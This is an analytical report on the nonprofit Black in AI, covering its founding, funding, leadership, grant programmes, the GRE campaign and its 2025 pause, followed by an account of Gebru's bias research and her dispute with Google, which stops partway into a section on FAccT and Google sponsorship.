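# Black in AI's influence on AI ethics, and its leaders' part in the dispute with AI safety

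## Black in AI and the people who have led it

Black in AI is a nonprofit membership organisation that works to bring more Black researchers into artificial intelligence and to give them more say in how the technology develops. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe founded it in 2017. It reported more than 6,500 members in 119 countries by May 2026 (Black in AI, 2026). Gebru later became a prominent critic of large technology companies and of the movement to prevent an AI catastrophe, so her views are easily mistaken for the organisation's.

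### From a mailing list to a charity

Before Black in AI was founded, Gebru kept a small mailing list. In a 2018 interview with MIT Technology Review, *We’re in a diversity crisis*, she recalled adding every Black person she came across in the field and writing to suggest that they be friends. In 2016, she counted six Black attendees, including herself, at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (now NeurIPS, then NIPS), a leading annual machine-learning conference, held that year in Barcelona. This pushed her to do more.

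A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) puts attendance at the conference at 5,231. Black in AI's website gives 5,500, which is roughly right. The MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*, an undated profile by one of the group's funders, gives 8,500, which is over 60% too high. That figure probably comes from Gebru, who in the 2018 interview described it as an estimate she had heard from someone at the conference.

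The choice of attendance figure makes little difference, since six people are about 0.11% of 5,231 and 0.07% of 8,500. The count of six is less reliable than either attendance figure, because one person made it by eye in a crowd of thousands. It is good evidence that Black researchers were very rare at the conference, but a poor baseline for measuring exactly how much their numbers grew afterwards.

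Gebru took the problem to Abebe, who was then at Cornell University. According to MacArthur's profile, Devin Guillory, later a doctoral student at Berkeley, and others it does not name also helped turn an email chain into a group. Their first event was a workshop alongside the 2017 conference in Long Beach, California. The announcement, which Microsoft (2017) hosted, lists five organisers: Abebe, Gebru (by then at Microsoft Research), Sarah M. Brown of Berkeley, Moustapha Cisse of Facebook AI Research and Sanmi Koyejo of the University of Illinois.

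The organisers set the rules to help people attend. The main conference had sold out, but the workshop didn't require a conference ticket, and some travel money was available. Presenters had to be Black researchers, though not necessarily the first author, and they could present finished, unfinished or already published research. At least two reviewers read each two-page abstract.

The announcement gave two reasons for wanting more Black people in the field: diversity itself and the prevention of bias in data. In her 2018 interview, Gebru linked the two by arguing that researchers tend to think a problem is unimportant if it does not affect them, and may not even know it exists if they never meet the people who have it. On this view, who works in a field partly determines what the field studies. The argument concerned AI as well as fairness to researchers, and it tied the organisation to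 the study of AI's harms from the start.

Black in AI completed its registration as a US charity, or 501(c)(3), in 2018, so some documents date the group to that year and others to 2017.

### What it does and who pays for it

Black in AI started as what conference organisers call an affinity group, an association of researchers who share an identity, run events and support one another at conferences. Its early work centred on its workshop and travel grants for people to attend it. It then added mentoring for graduate school applicants, support for early-career professors, summer research programmes and a scheme to match Black entrepreneurs with investors. In an October 2024 post introducing its new website, Black in AI described a further turn towards policy, including conversations with White House officials about AI regulation. Black in AI (2025) divides this work into two areas, one for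 membership and events and the other for programmes in education, research, policy and entrepreneurship.

MacArthur's profile of Black in AI, from about 2021 or 2022, lists 3,800 members in more than 50 countries. By 2023, membership had grown to 5,900 in 117 countries, according to Cause IQ's *Black in Ai*, a page built from tax filings. These are the organisation's own counts of people who have signed up, and joining is free, so they are a weak guide to how many take part.

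Foundations supply much of Black in AI's money, and MacArthur's giving is the best documented. It gave $10,000 in 2018 for that year's workshop, $150,000 in 2019 for the workshop and long-term planning, and $300,000 in 2020 for general support. The MacArthur Foundation's list of grants, *Black in AI*, also shows $300,000 in 2023 and another $300,000 in 2025, for a total of $1,060,000. The list is useful evidence of what MacArthur paid, but as a funder MacArthur has an interest in praising the results.

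Other funders contributed from 2021 onward. The Ford Foundation's *General support to improve and strengthen Black representation in artificial intelligence* records $450,000 for the four years to March 2025, and the foundation approved another $100,000 for the following year. The Sloan Foundation's *Black in AI* (2021) records $249,960 to support Black scholars from graduate school to faculty posts, with Abebe as the named investigator. Cause IQ also lists $500,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages giving accounts for outside donors, so the money may have come from one of them.

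Siviq republishes the organisation's 2024 tax return, although public copies of such returns leave out donors' names. Contributions rose from $933,972 in 2020 to a peak of $1,610,067 in 2022, then fell to $476,629 in 2024. The organisation spent $1,258,839 in 2024, about 60% of it on programmes, and ended the year with a deficit of $778,303. Part of the fall in income may be due to timing, because in 2023 the organisation switched from recording money when it arrives to recording it when it is due, which can put all of a multi-year grant in its first year.

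Black in AI still held about $2 million at the end of 2024, enough to cover two and a half more years of deficits of that size. It is vulnerable to the decisions of a few donors, because at least $3.1 million of the $5.2 million it received from 2020 to 2024 came from donors who each gave more than 2% of the total.

### Who has led it

Gebru was president of Black in AI in its early years. Siviq's *Timnit Gebru*, which gathers entries from nonprofit tax returns, lists her in that post for 2018, 2019 and 2020, unpaid, for 15 to 20 hours a week, and has no later entries. The site matches people by name alone, but two people called Timnit Gebru are unlikely to have led the same small charity. In the last of those years, on 2 December 2020, Google forced her out of its ethical AI team (MIT Technology Review, 2020). She published most of her criticism of AI safety after that.

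Abebe stayed longer. Give Freely's summary of the 2022 return lists her as a director alongside Guillory, and this is her last documented post. The 2024 return lists neither founder, so she had left the board by 2024 at the latest. In 2026 the organisation's leadership page names neither woman, even among its former board members, though its history credits both as founders. Gebru now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a separate organisation she founded after leaving Google.

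Koyejo, one of the five organisers of the 2017 workshop, became president in about 2021 and chairs the board as of 2026. He also sits on the board of the foundation behind NeurIPS, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute at Stanford University. Gelyn Watkins is chief executive, a full-time salaried post. An unpaid president and volunteers previously ran the organisation, which still had only three employees according to its 2024 return.

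The rest of the board is new. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Natalye Paquin, chief operating officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, joined in June 2025. Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, joined in May 2026. Of the five people on the 2024 return, only Koyejo and Watkins remain in office. Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist by training, leads the policy work. An advisory board includes William Isaac, head of ethics research at Google DeepMind, and Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who works on AI at Mastercard.

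### AI ethics, AI safety and longtermism

Gebru's later dispute was with parts of AI safety, and it turns on five terms that people outside the field often run together.

In this report, AI ethics means research and advocacy on bias, accountability, labour, privacy and other harms from AI systems and the companies that build them. Gebru gave some typical examples in 2018. A researcher can test a model separately on people of different races, genders and ages, since a good average score can hide poor results for one group. A company can publish the recommended uses and known flaws of a data set, so that a start-up knows about them before using it. She also thought that nobody should be using machine learning for some tasks yet.

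AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of human control as AI grows more capable. A criminal might misuse a model, for example, by getting its help with a cyberattack. Loss of control means a system pursues aims its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it.

Koyejo's own research is an example of how the two fields overlap. He studies how well a model's test scores predict its behaviour once people use it. In TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026), he argued that a hospital, a school district or a regulator should be able to ask whether an evaluation means anything in its own setting. Much the same measurement problem arises in AI ethics, where a hospital might worry that a model could serve some patients worse than others, and in AI safety, where it might worry that the model could fail badly under attack.

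An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Besides AI, common examples include nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A lot of work in AI safety concerns smaller disasters. A person can also fear extinction simply because it would kill everyone now alive.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. For example, if 10 trillion people will live as long as humanity survives, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could hope to save today. Critics dispute both of the argument's assumptions, that possible future people count about as much as living people and that we can trust very small probabilities that nobody can check.

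Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. Many of its members give to global health, where researchers can measure the results. Others fund work on AI risk, often for longtermist reasons, which is one reason the movement comes up so often in arguments about AI safety. But someone can research AI safety without being an effective altruist, and effective altruists don't have to be longtermists.

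### The organisation, its leaders and its members

Black in AI acts officially when its board or staff do something in its name. One example is a white paper on AI and Black Americans, written for the policy work of the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of the US Congress. *Gelyn Watkins*, a page from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the paper as a collaboration with Black in AI. It is fair to credit or criticise the organisation for the contents of a document like that.

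In June 2026 Meta announced that it had hired Koyejo and his co-founders at Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, to work on security at its Superintelligence Labs. Koyejo made that move as a researcher and businessman. It did not commit Black in AI to Meta's plans, just as Gebru's attacks on longtermism do not commit the organisation to her views. If everything its leaders did in their own names counted as its policy, Black in AI would be both opposing the race to build ever more general AI and helping to staff it.

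Even while in office, leaders do not necessarily act on behalf of Black in AI. Gebru's 2020 dispute with Google was about her job and a research paper there, whatever title she held at Black in AI. An official response from Black in AI to her dismissal, however, would be the organisation's own act.

Members are less closely tied to Black in AI, since thousands of people signed up for free and have not agreed on any set of opinions. One member, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was thinking of leaving AI when she came across the 2017 workshop, and she told MacArthur that she did not think she would be in the field without it. She later investigated AI systems for bias as a Mozilla Foundation fellow. If her recollection is right, Black in AI deserves credit for helping to keep her in the field, but the investigations and any changes they led to are her own work.

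## Conference access, graduate admissions and the 2025 pause

Black in AI's oldest programme helped researchers attend NeurIPS and present work there. If reviewers accepted a paper for the workshop, its first author could get a travel grant and a place at sponsored career events, though applicants also had to show financial need, according to Black in AI's *Research Travel Grant Program*.

In its *Call For Submissions 2024* (2024), Black in AI invited position papers, surveys and papers on neglected uses of AI for its workshop, alongside new results, and left authors free to publish the same work elsewhere. This suited people early in their careers, who could get comments on a paper and still submit it to a journal. These terms also make the number of accepted papers a better guide to participation than to research quality.

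Presenters could also meet people able to hire or fund them. Black in AI (2022) listed Microsoft, Meta, Apple, NVIDIA and IBM among that year's sponsors, but not Google, whose sponsorship the group had refused. Hernan Dario Benitez Restrepo, a grantee in 2023, got the contact details of an IBM researcher who might help fund turning laboratory work into a usable product. His account comes from a testimonial that Black in AI chose for its home page, so it does not show how often the programme helped people in this way.

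### How many grants, and how much money

Black in AI has published three conflicting sets of totals for its grants. The first row below comes from a June 2025 letter to members, *BAI’s NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025), in which the group also counted grantees from more than 40 countries. The second comes from the group's account of its history, and the third from its page on the grants.

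| Where Black in AI gives the figures | Grantees | Money | Rough average |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 letter | more than 600 | more than $2 million | $3,300 |
| History page | more than 400 | more than $2 million | $5,000 |
| Travel grant page | 519 | more than $1 million | $1,900 |

The gap in the number of people may come partly from outdated web pages, or from counting people on one page and grants on another. The money is harder to reconcile. If the programme had spent $1 million by its 519th grant and $2 million by its 600th, the last 81 grants would have cost over $12,000 each. More likely, either "more than $1 million" was well below the actual total or the $2 million includes other spending. In the body of the letter, the group called the $2 million "funding" for its community, which could cover more than travel. But in the summary above the letter it described the whole sum as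 travel grants, and in its history it wrote that the money had helped people attend major conferences.

An average of $3,300 is believable for an intercontinental flight and several nights in a hotel. But the travel grant page also lists 478 accepted papers, fewer than the 519 grantees. Either some grantees were not first authors on accepted papers, or the two counts cover different years.

By the highest count, the programme made about 75 grants a year over eight years. NeurIPS met online in 2020 and 2021, so it made closer to 100 grants for each year when people could travel. That is a small share of a conference of more than 10,000 people, but far more than the six Black attendees Gebru counted in 2016.

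### Whether the conference changed

Stanford's *2021 AI Index Report*, part of an annual series on AI statistics, reported that attendance at Black in AI's workshop grew 2.6-fold from 2017 to 2019, and the number of accepted papers grew 2.1-fold. The report used Black in AI's data and left out 2020 because of the pandemic. Attendance at NeurIPS as a whole grew about 1.6-fold over the same period, from about 8,000 to about 13,000. The workshop grew faster than the conference, although first events often start small.

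The index also included Black in AI's much bolder claim that it had helped to raise the number of Black people at major AI conferences 40-fold. If the starting point was Gebru's six, a 40-fold rise means about 240 people, or 1.8% of attendees at a conference of 13,000. The Black share would then have risen 16- or 17-fold from 0.11% in 2016, depending on the attendance figure for that year. Both multiples depend heavily on the first count and would halve if Gebru had missed six people in the crowd.

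Workshop attendance can't settle the matter, because the workshop was open to people of every race. Black in AI admits in its history of the group that it doesn't always have official numbers.

Researchers outside the group noticed the same gap. Freire and Porcaro (2020) wrote in *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* that conferences had tried mentoring, travel grants and special workshops but had no way to assess what these achieved. Their proposal grew into DivinAI, a project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Anyone can add data on a conference to its website. Within a year of the project's presentation, the site had indicators for NeurIPS and several other large conferences (*Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences*, 2022).

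DivinAI concentrates on gender, geography and the balance between universities and companies, none of which can substitute for data on race. If the data record where people work, a Nigerian doctoral student at Stanford may count as American, and a white professor in Cape Town would count as African. Volunteers can look up a speaker's employer online, but they can't reliably find out how the speaker identifies.

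A sound measure would therefore have to start with the attendees. The conference could put the same voluntary question about race on its registration form each year and publish the response rate, which matters a great deal when the group is small. Suppose that 10,000 people attend, 6,000 answer and 120 of those say they are Black. Black attendees would make up 2% of those who answered, but they could be as little as 1.2% of all attendees if none of them skipped the question, or well above 2% if many did.

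This would show whether the conference had changed, but not whether Black in AI was the cause. More Black students might have entered the field anyway, as AI grew and universities in Africa expanded their teaching of it. Black in AI could isolate the effect of a grant by comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed one, and checking several years later who had published, entered a PhD programme or found a research job. Drawing lots among equally qualified applicants would be better still, and is fair when there isn't enough money for everyone.

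### Visa refusals and Addis Ababa

Canadian officials refused visas to many African researchers who planned to attend the 2018 workshop in Montreal, and to others before the 2019 workshop in Vancouver. These researchers could not use the programme's travel grants, though they were among the people it was most intended to help.

In November 2018, the organisers of another leading machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), announced that their 2020 meeting would be in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. African researchers had struggled to get visas for years, and that wider problem is a more plausible influence on the choice than the Montreal refusals alone, though people often link the choice to those refusals. The 2019 refusals cannot have caused it because they came after the announcement. The first refusals became news only shortly before the announcement,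 and finding a venue for thousands of people usually takes longer than a few weeks.

The pandemic forced ICLR online in 2020, so the Addis Ababa meeting never took place. The conference met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali, Rwanda.

NeurIPS has begun to spread its conference across several countries. In 2025 it met in San Diego, with some events in Mexico City, and NeurIPS (2026) announced a main conference in Sydney with satellite events in Paris and Atlanta. Someone who can't get a visa for one country may be able to enter another. But none of the five cities is in Africa, so most researchers living in Africa still need a visa and an expensive flight.

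### Credit for changes at NeurIPS

The MacArthur Foundation credits advocacy by "Black in AI and others" with NeurIPS's adoption of a code of conduct that prohibits bullying and harassment and a rule that papers must discuss their potential effects on society. MacArthur was funding part of Black in AI's work when it published this, and its wording does not show who did most of the persuading.

Both reforms had other supporters. Women in Machine Learning, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) dates to 2006, had been organising in the field for over a decade before Black in AI existed, and harassment at conferences was an obvious concern for its members. In 2018, the computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues publicly proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS began requiring statements on societal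 impact in 2020 and replaced the compulsory section with a checklist the next year.

Black in AI plausibly helped. It had been bringing people worried about biased data to the conference since 2017, and organisers are more likely to act on a complaint from hundreds of attendees than from six. But such different groups were pressing for the same changes that NeurIPS might well have adopted both without Black in AI.

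The case is stronger for the affinity groups that came later. MacArthur names Queer in AI, Latinx in AI and Indigenous in AI as groups that Black in AI inspired. The order of events fits for at least one of them, since the LatinX workshop joined the NeurIPS programme in 2018, according to NeurIPS (2025), a year after Black in AI's first. AIhub's *Affinity group round-up from NeurIPS 2022* (2022) lists seven affinity groups with workshops there, including one for North Africans and one for the Global South. The similar names also suggest that organisers were copying a model they had seen work. Women in Machine Learning had been running workshops for years before Black in AI did, but Black in AI probably showed other minorities that they could use the model too.

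### Mentoring and the GRE

Black in AI also started a mentoring programme for graduate school applicants, to increase the number of people with research to present at conferences. The programme had five participants in its first year. By the 2019–20 academic year it had accepted 95 people, and nearly 250 applicants received some support, according to MacArthur.

Mentors read application essays and explained what admissions committees look for, which students at leading universities often learn from their professors. Participants also shared documents that explained the process and, at one time, could get scholarships towards the cost of applying, according to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Black in AI*. The programme studied the barriers its applicants faced and pressed universities to remove them.

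One of those barriers was the GRE, a standardised test of verbal, mathematical and writing skills that many American graduate schools required. It costs about $200, a serious expense in much of Africa, and some applicants must also travel to a test centre. Critics add that scores partly reflect applicants' family wealth. In its June 2025 letter, Black in AI claimed to have persuaded more than 20 leading institutions to drop the GRE for computer science, and to have secured over 700 application fee waivers.

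A reasonable argument for keeping the GRE is that a high score gives a student a way to stand out when the admissions committee knows little about their university, as may be the case with one in Ghana or Cameroon. Without scores, the committee may rely more on letters from professors it knows, which favours students from famous universities. Dropping the GRE saves applicants money, but whether it helps Black applicants get in depends on what committees use in its place.

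The best evidence that it helped comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where one entering class in computer science included 13 Black students. Eight people in the class had been through Black in AI's programme, MacArthur reports. Abebe said that dropping the GRE had raised the number of Black students and helped other applicants too. As a Berkeley professor she was well placed to know, but she was also a director of Black in AI and had campaigned for the change.

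The figure of thirteen is hard to interpret because MacArthur does not give the numbers for earlier years. Berkeley might also have admitted some of the eight participants without the mentoring, since people who seek out a mentoring programme tend to be organised and ambitious.

The timing makes it even harder to say what the GRE campaign achieved. The pandemic closed test centres in 2020, and many universities suspended the requirement because applicants could not sit the exam. Graduate programmes in the life sciences had already been dropping the GRE for several years, for reasons unrelated to Black in AI. Some of the 20 or more institutions would probably have done the same without the campaign.

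Records from the departments could help separate these causes. If a department acted before March 2020 and cited Black in AI's research, the group deserves much of the credit. If it suspended the test that summer and brought it back once the centres reopened, the pandemic is enough to explain the change. The most interesting cases are departments that suspended the test in 2020 and never restored it, because the pandemic explains the suspension but not the decision to keep it in place. A campaign that only made a temporary change permanent would still have achieved something.

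If each fee waiver was worth $100, 700 waivers saved applicants about $70,000. Someone applying to ten universities could receive several, so far fewer than 700 people may have benefited.

Black in AI relaunched the mentoring programme in 2023 as Emerging Leaders in AI, a free six-month course. More than 590 people applied for the first round, and the group selected 127. It promised to publish the results on its course page, *Emerging Leaders in AI (ELAI)*, by summer 2024, but the page still gives none. This is a missed opportunity, because the 460 or so unsuccessful applicants are a natural comparison group. If Black in AI knew how many people in each group later entered graduate school, it could roughly estimate the programme's effect, after allowing for having picked the candidates it thought best.

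National statistics can't yet fill the gap. The 2021 index put the Black share of new AI PhDs among US residents at 2.4% in 2019, using the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of North American computing departments. That figure is only a baseline for judging Black in AI. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so nobody whom the mentoring programme helped into a PhD could have finished by 2019, and students who entered in 2021 are only now starting to graduate. The figure also leaves out foreign students on temporary visas, among them many of the Africans the programme serves. It will also vary from year to year, because 2.4% of 200 graduates is only about five people.

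### The 2025 pause

On 30 June 2025, Black in AI announced in a letter signed by Koyejo and Watkins that it would not hold a workshop at NeurIPS that year or award travel grants. The eighth workshop, in Vancouver in December 2024, was the last before the pause. Koyejo and Watkins called the pause a chance to evaluate the programmes' long-term impact and to look for "scalable and sustainable" forms of support. They also mentioned members' changing needs, supporters' priorities and the state of the research world, and asked members which activities would be most valuable.

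Money may have been one reason for the pause. Black in AI ran a deficit of $778,303 in 2024, and the reference to supporters' priorities could mean that some no longer wanted to pay for travel. At $3,300 each, 75 to 100 grants cost roughly $250,000 to $330,000, so stopping them would save about a third of a deficit that size, not counting the cost of the workshop.

Black in AI still had about $2 million at the end of 2024, and the MacArthur and Ford foundations were giving it general support in 2025. It could have spent some of this money on another workshop, so the pause looks more like a choice about priorities than a forced closure. The pause also fits a change of direction that had begun by October 2024, when the group wrote that it had "expanded beyond conferences".

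The pause also came as many American companies and the federal government were cutting diversity programmes, though Koyejo and Watkins did not mention the political climate. A general retreat from diversity work can't explain the pause by itself, because NeurIPS was still hosting affinity groups. Its programme lists workshops for women, Latin Americans, Muslims, Indigenous people, queer researchers and newcomers to the field (NeurIPS, 2025). The retreat could still have contributed if Black in AI's corporate sponsors withdrew while those of other groups stayed, but Koyejo and Watkins did not say in the letter whether any did.

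Neither the workshop nor the grants had returned by June 2026. Black in AI normally announces the dates for its grants in April or May, but in June the newest item in its list of *Articles* was the appointment of a board member. It also had no event at ICML in July, where four other affinity groups met. Black in AI could still return at NeurIPS, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, because groups had until 28 June to propose an event. NeurIPS (2026) still lists it as an example of an affinity group in the call for social events, but organisers often reuse such text.

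According to *CFP*, a call for papers (Yang, 2026), Muslims in ML is offering authors help to attend the 2026 conference, with part of the support coming from NeurIPS's own affinity programme. Black in AI could bring back its grants in the same way, with the conference paying some of the travel costs while the group concentrated on finding and mentoring researchers.

The graduate programme has continued, and Black in AI took applications until 21 June 2026 from people applying to universities between October 2026 and March 2027, as Opportunities for Youth's *Emerging Leaders in AI* (2026) reports. Participants may get a mentor, practice interviews and help claiming fee waivers, but they must pay for the GRE and any remaining application fees themselves.

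## Research on AI bias and the break with Google

Inioluwa Deborah Raji's story is the best evidence that Black in AI affected who does research on bias. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a WIRED article, tells it in the most detail. In 2017 Raji was a programmer at Clarifai, an AI start-up, and had helped build a system to detect nudity and violence in photos. Her team found that the system was more likely to flag pictures of people of colour, because they appeared more often in the pornography and other material used to train it. She was standing in the conference lobby in Long Beach, doubting that the field was for her, when Gebru waved from across the room and invited her to the first Black in AI workshop. Raji changed her flight to attend.

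She told the MacArthur Foundation that she met people there who cared about the same problems, and that she "felt less crazy". This is one person's memory from several years later. Gebru's wave had as much to do with her experience as the programme did, but Gebru could invite her only because the workshop existed.

Raji later specialised in auditing, or testing a finished AI system to find out whom it fails. She ran the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, a study of face-analysis software described below. She and Gebru also wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) with seven others. A model card is a short public document describing where a model works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted the idea.

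### Guillory's case against the universities

Devin Guillory, who helped turn Gebru's email chain into Black in AI, was more concerned with how universities choose and treat their researchers. *Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community* (Guillory, 2020), which he wrote in his own name, addressed colleagues who were asking what they could do after the police killing of George Floyd.

Guillory traced racial inequality in the field to unequal resources, segregated social networks and biased measures of merit, and argued that these reinforce one another. A student with little computing power publishes less and meets fewer established researchers. An admissions committee may then mistake a thin application for a lack of promise. He advised committees to take more risks on applicants who don't resemble their past successes.

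His strongest evidence is that Black students earned more than 4% of American bachelor's degrees in computer science but no more than 1% of PhDs, so a shortage of undergraduates can't be the whole explanation. Historically Black colleges had a tenth as many students as the 115 leading research universities but produced more of the Black graduates. These colleges have less money for research, and PhD programmes favour applicants with research experience.

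Unpaid research posts add to the problem. Suppose a department has six unpaid and four paid places for undergraduate researchers, and only well-off students can afford to work for nothing. If those students also win half of the paid places, they hold eight of the ten places, and the department draws many of its future PhD students from that group.

Guillory's figures do not show which obstacle matters most. He thought low pay during a PhD was a serious one, since the median white family in America has about ten times the wealth of the median Black family. If pay is the main obstacle, changing admissions alone will achieve little. He had no patience for debates about whether racism exists, but people who agree that it does may still need to know which remedy to fund first.

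He also asked professors which companies they took money from. He urged organisations to set their own "ethical lines", partly to avoid a future scandal, but offered no rule for doing so. Black in AI had to set an ethical line of its own ten months later.

### The claims about FAccT and EAAMO

MacArthur credits Black in AI with helping to inspire two academic conferences, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main research conference on those subjects. The dates are strong evidence against this claim.

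FAccT grew out of a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which Hardt and Barocas first held in December 2014, three years before Black in AI's first event. By 2016 it could fill a hall at New York University's law school. FAccT's organisers credited this workshop, and others on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency, when they announced the first full conference for February 2018. The conference came less than three months after Black in AI's first workshop, but its programme included 17 peer-reviewed papers, which take months to collect and review, so planning must have begun before Black in AI's workshop.

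There is little reason to think that Black in AI inspired the creation of FAccT, although its co-founder Gebru later helped to shape the conference. VentureBeat calls her a co-founder of FAccT, which would give the claim some support, but the conference's 2018 list of organisers includes her only as an ordinary member of a large programme committee. She had not attended the 2016 or 2017 workshops that preceded it. She took on larger roles later, as an organiser in 2019 and a programme committee chair in 2021.

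The other conference, Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO), covers the use of algorithms and economic design to help disadvantaged groups. MacArthur's claim is at least possible for EAAMO, because the first conference took place in October 2021. Rediet Abebe was one of its three programme chairs and also a director of Black in AI.

However, EAAMO began as a reading group, Mechanism Design for Social Good, which Abebe started with Kira Goldner in 2016, before Black in AI existed. The group held its first workshop in 2017. *Invitation to Participate in the ACM Conference on Equity and Access* (Abebe, Lo and Stoica, 2021) credits that series of workshops and does not mention Black in AI. Abebe may well have used what she learned from running one group to run the other, but having a founder in common is enough to explain the resemblance, even if neither group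 inspired the other.

### *Gender Shades*

Gebru's best-known research on bias also began outside Black in AI. Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT, had noticed that some face-detection programs worked less well on Black people. Gebru began advising her in about 2016. They presented their results as researchers from MIT and Microsoft at the first FAccT conference on 24 February 2018, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* (2018).

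In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two standard collections of test photos using a dermatologist-approved scale of skin types. About 80% of the people in one collection and 86% in the other had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get a high score.

They then built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They ran the portraits through three commercial services that classify faces as male or female. Microsoft's service classified about 94% of the faces correctly, but all of its mistakes were on women or darker-skinned men.

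In 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same three services and added two more, from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each service got wrong.

| Service | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
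| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The gaps in the first test are far too large to be due to chance, even though it included only about 270 darker-skinned women. A stronger objection is that differences in photography might have caused some of the errors, since most of the darker faces came from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at the South African faces alone, and found the same pattern.

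The second test suggests that publicity led the companies to improve their products. All three companies named in the first study improved sharply, and all three did better in 2018 than Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the test. This is not proof, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too. Companies can also tune a product to a known test without making it much better elsewhere.

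Amazon objected that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what the police want from such software. That is true, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested recognition in 2019. Many of the 189 algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The most accurate algorithms showed much smaller gaps, so gaps that large were not inevitable.

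*Gender Shades* and the repeat test were their authors' own work, not Black in AI's.

### *Stochastic Parrots*

Google began recruiting Gebru at Black in AI's 2017 workshop, where Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, two of the company's leading AI researchers, suggested that she join them. Margaret Mitchell later offered to co-lead Google's ethical AI team with her, and Gebru started in September 2018.

Two years later, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender began a paper on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Mitchell and other colleagues joined them. Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reviewed existing research and reported no new experiments.

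Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that the harm from the energy used to train large language models falls partly on poor countries whose languages the models serve badly. They also argued that the training text was too large for anyone to check properly. Google's BERT had learned from 3.3 billion words and OpenAI's GPT-3 from almost half a trillion. Text from the web contains a lot of racist and sexist language and over-represents the people who post the most, so a model trained on it may repeat their prejudices.

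Their last main argument was that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to how likely they are, without knowing what they mean. Readers, however, take fluent text as a sign of understanding. A high score on a language test might therefore be weak evidence that a machine understands language. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted developers to choose and document their data carefully, and to consider the risks before building a larger model.

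"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that language models imitate text without understanding its meaning. This argument has held up least well, because later models can do much that is hard to explain as mimicry. The paper's concern about training data has held up better, since more capable models can still learn from text that nobody has checked.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

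Dean knew about the paper by October 2020 and told Gebru that he would learn from reading it. Simonite reports that it passed Google's internal review before the authors submitted it to FAccT. Dean later said that they had not followed the proper approval process.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the day after Thanksgiving. Bengio, by then Gebru's manager, had a document listing objections to the paper, but Kacholia had told him only to read it aloud to Gebru. According to Gebru, the document described the paper as too bleak and suggested no specific changes. Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

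On 1 December Gebru offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after giving her team time to prepare. The same day she emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected her terms the next day and ended her employment at once, citing that email as conduct unfit for a manager.

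Gebru says Google fired her. Dean told staff that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted (Fortune, 2020). The sequence of emails fits her account better, because she had threatened to resign on certain conditions and at a later date, and Google chose a date she had not offered.

Dean's main public complaint was that the paper left out newer research on making models use less energy. He also thought it ignored work on reducing bias. These criticisms may have been fair, but authors normally fix missing references by adding them. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper in early 2021. By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review.

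Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why. Gebru blamed censorship, racism and sexism. Some colleagues suspected a turf war with other teams at Google that worked on responsible AI, and some thought Gebru was too confrontational. These explanations are compatible. For example, an executive who already found her difficult would have had less patience with a paper criticising an important product.

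Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. A company spokeswoman told Times Higher Education that Mitchell had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Google's security complaint is more specific than its case against Gebru, but harder for outsiders to judge without seeing what Mitchell copied.

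### The refusal of May 2021

FAccT acted against Google before Black in AI did. It suspended the company's sponsorship on 2 March 2021, according to The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers*. Michael Ekstrand, the sponsorship co-chair, told Inside Higher Ed that Google's researchers could still attend and present their work.

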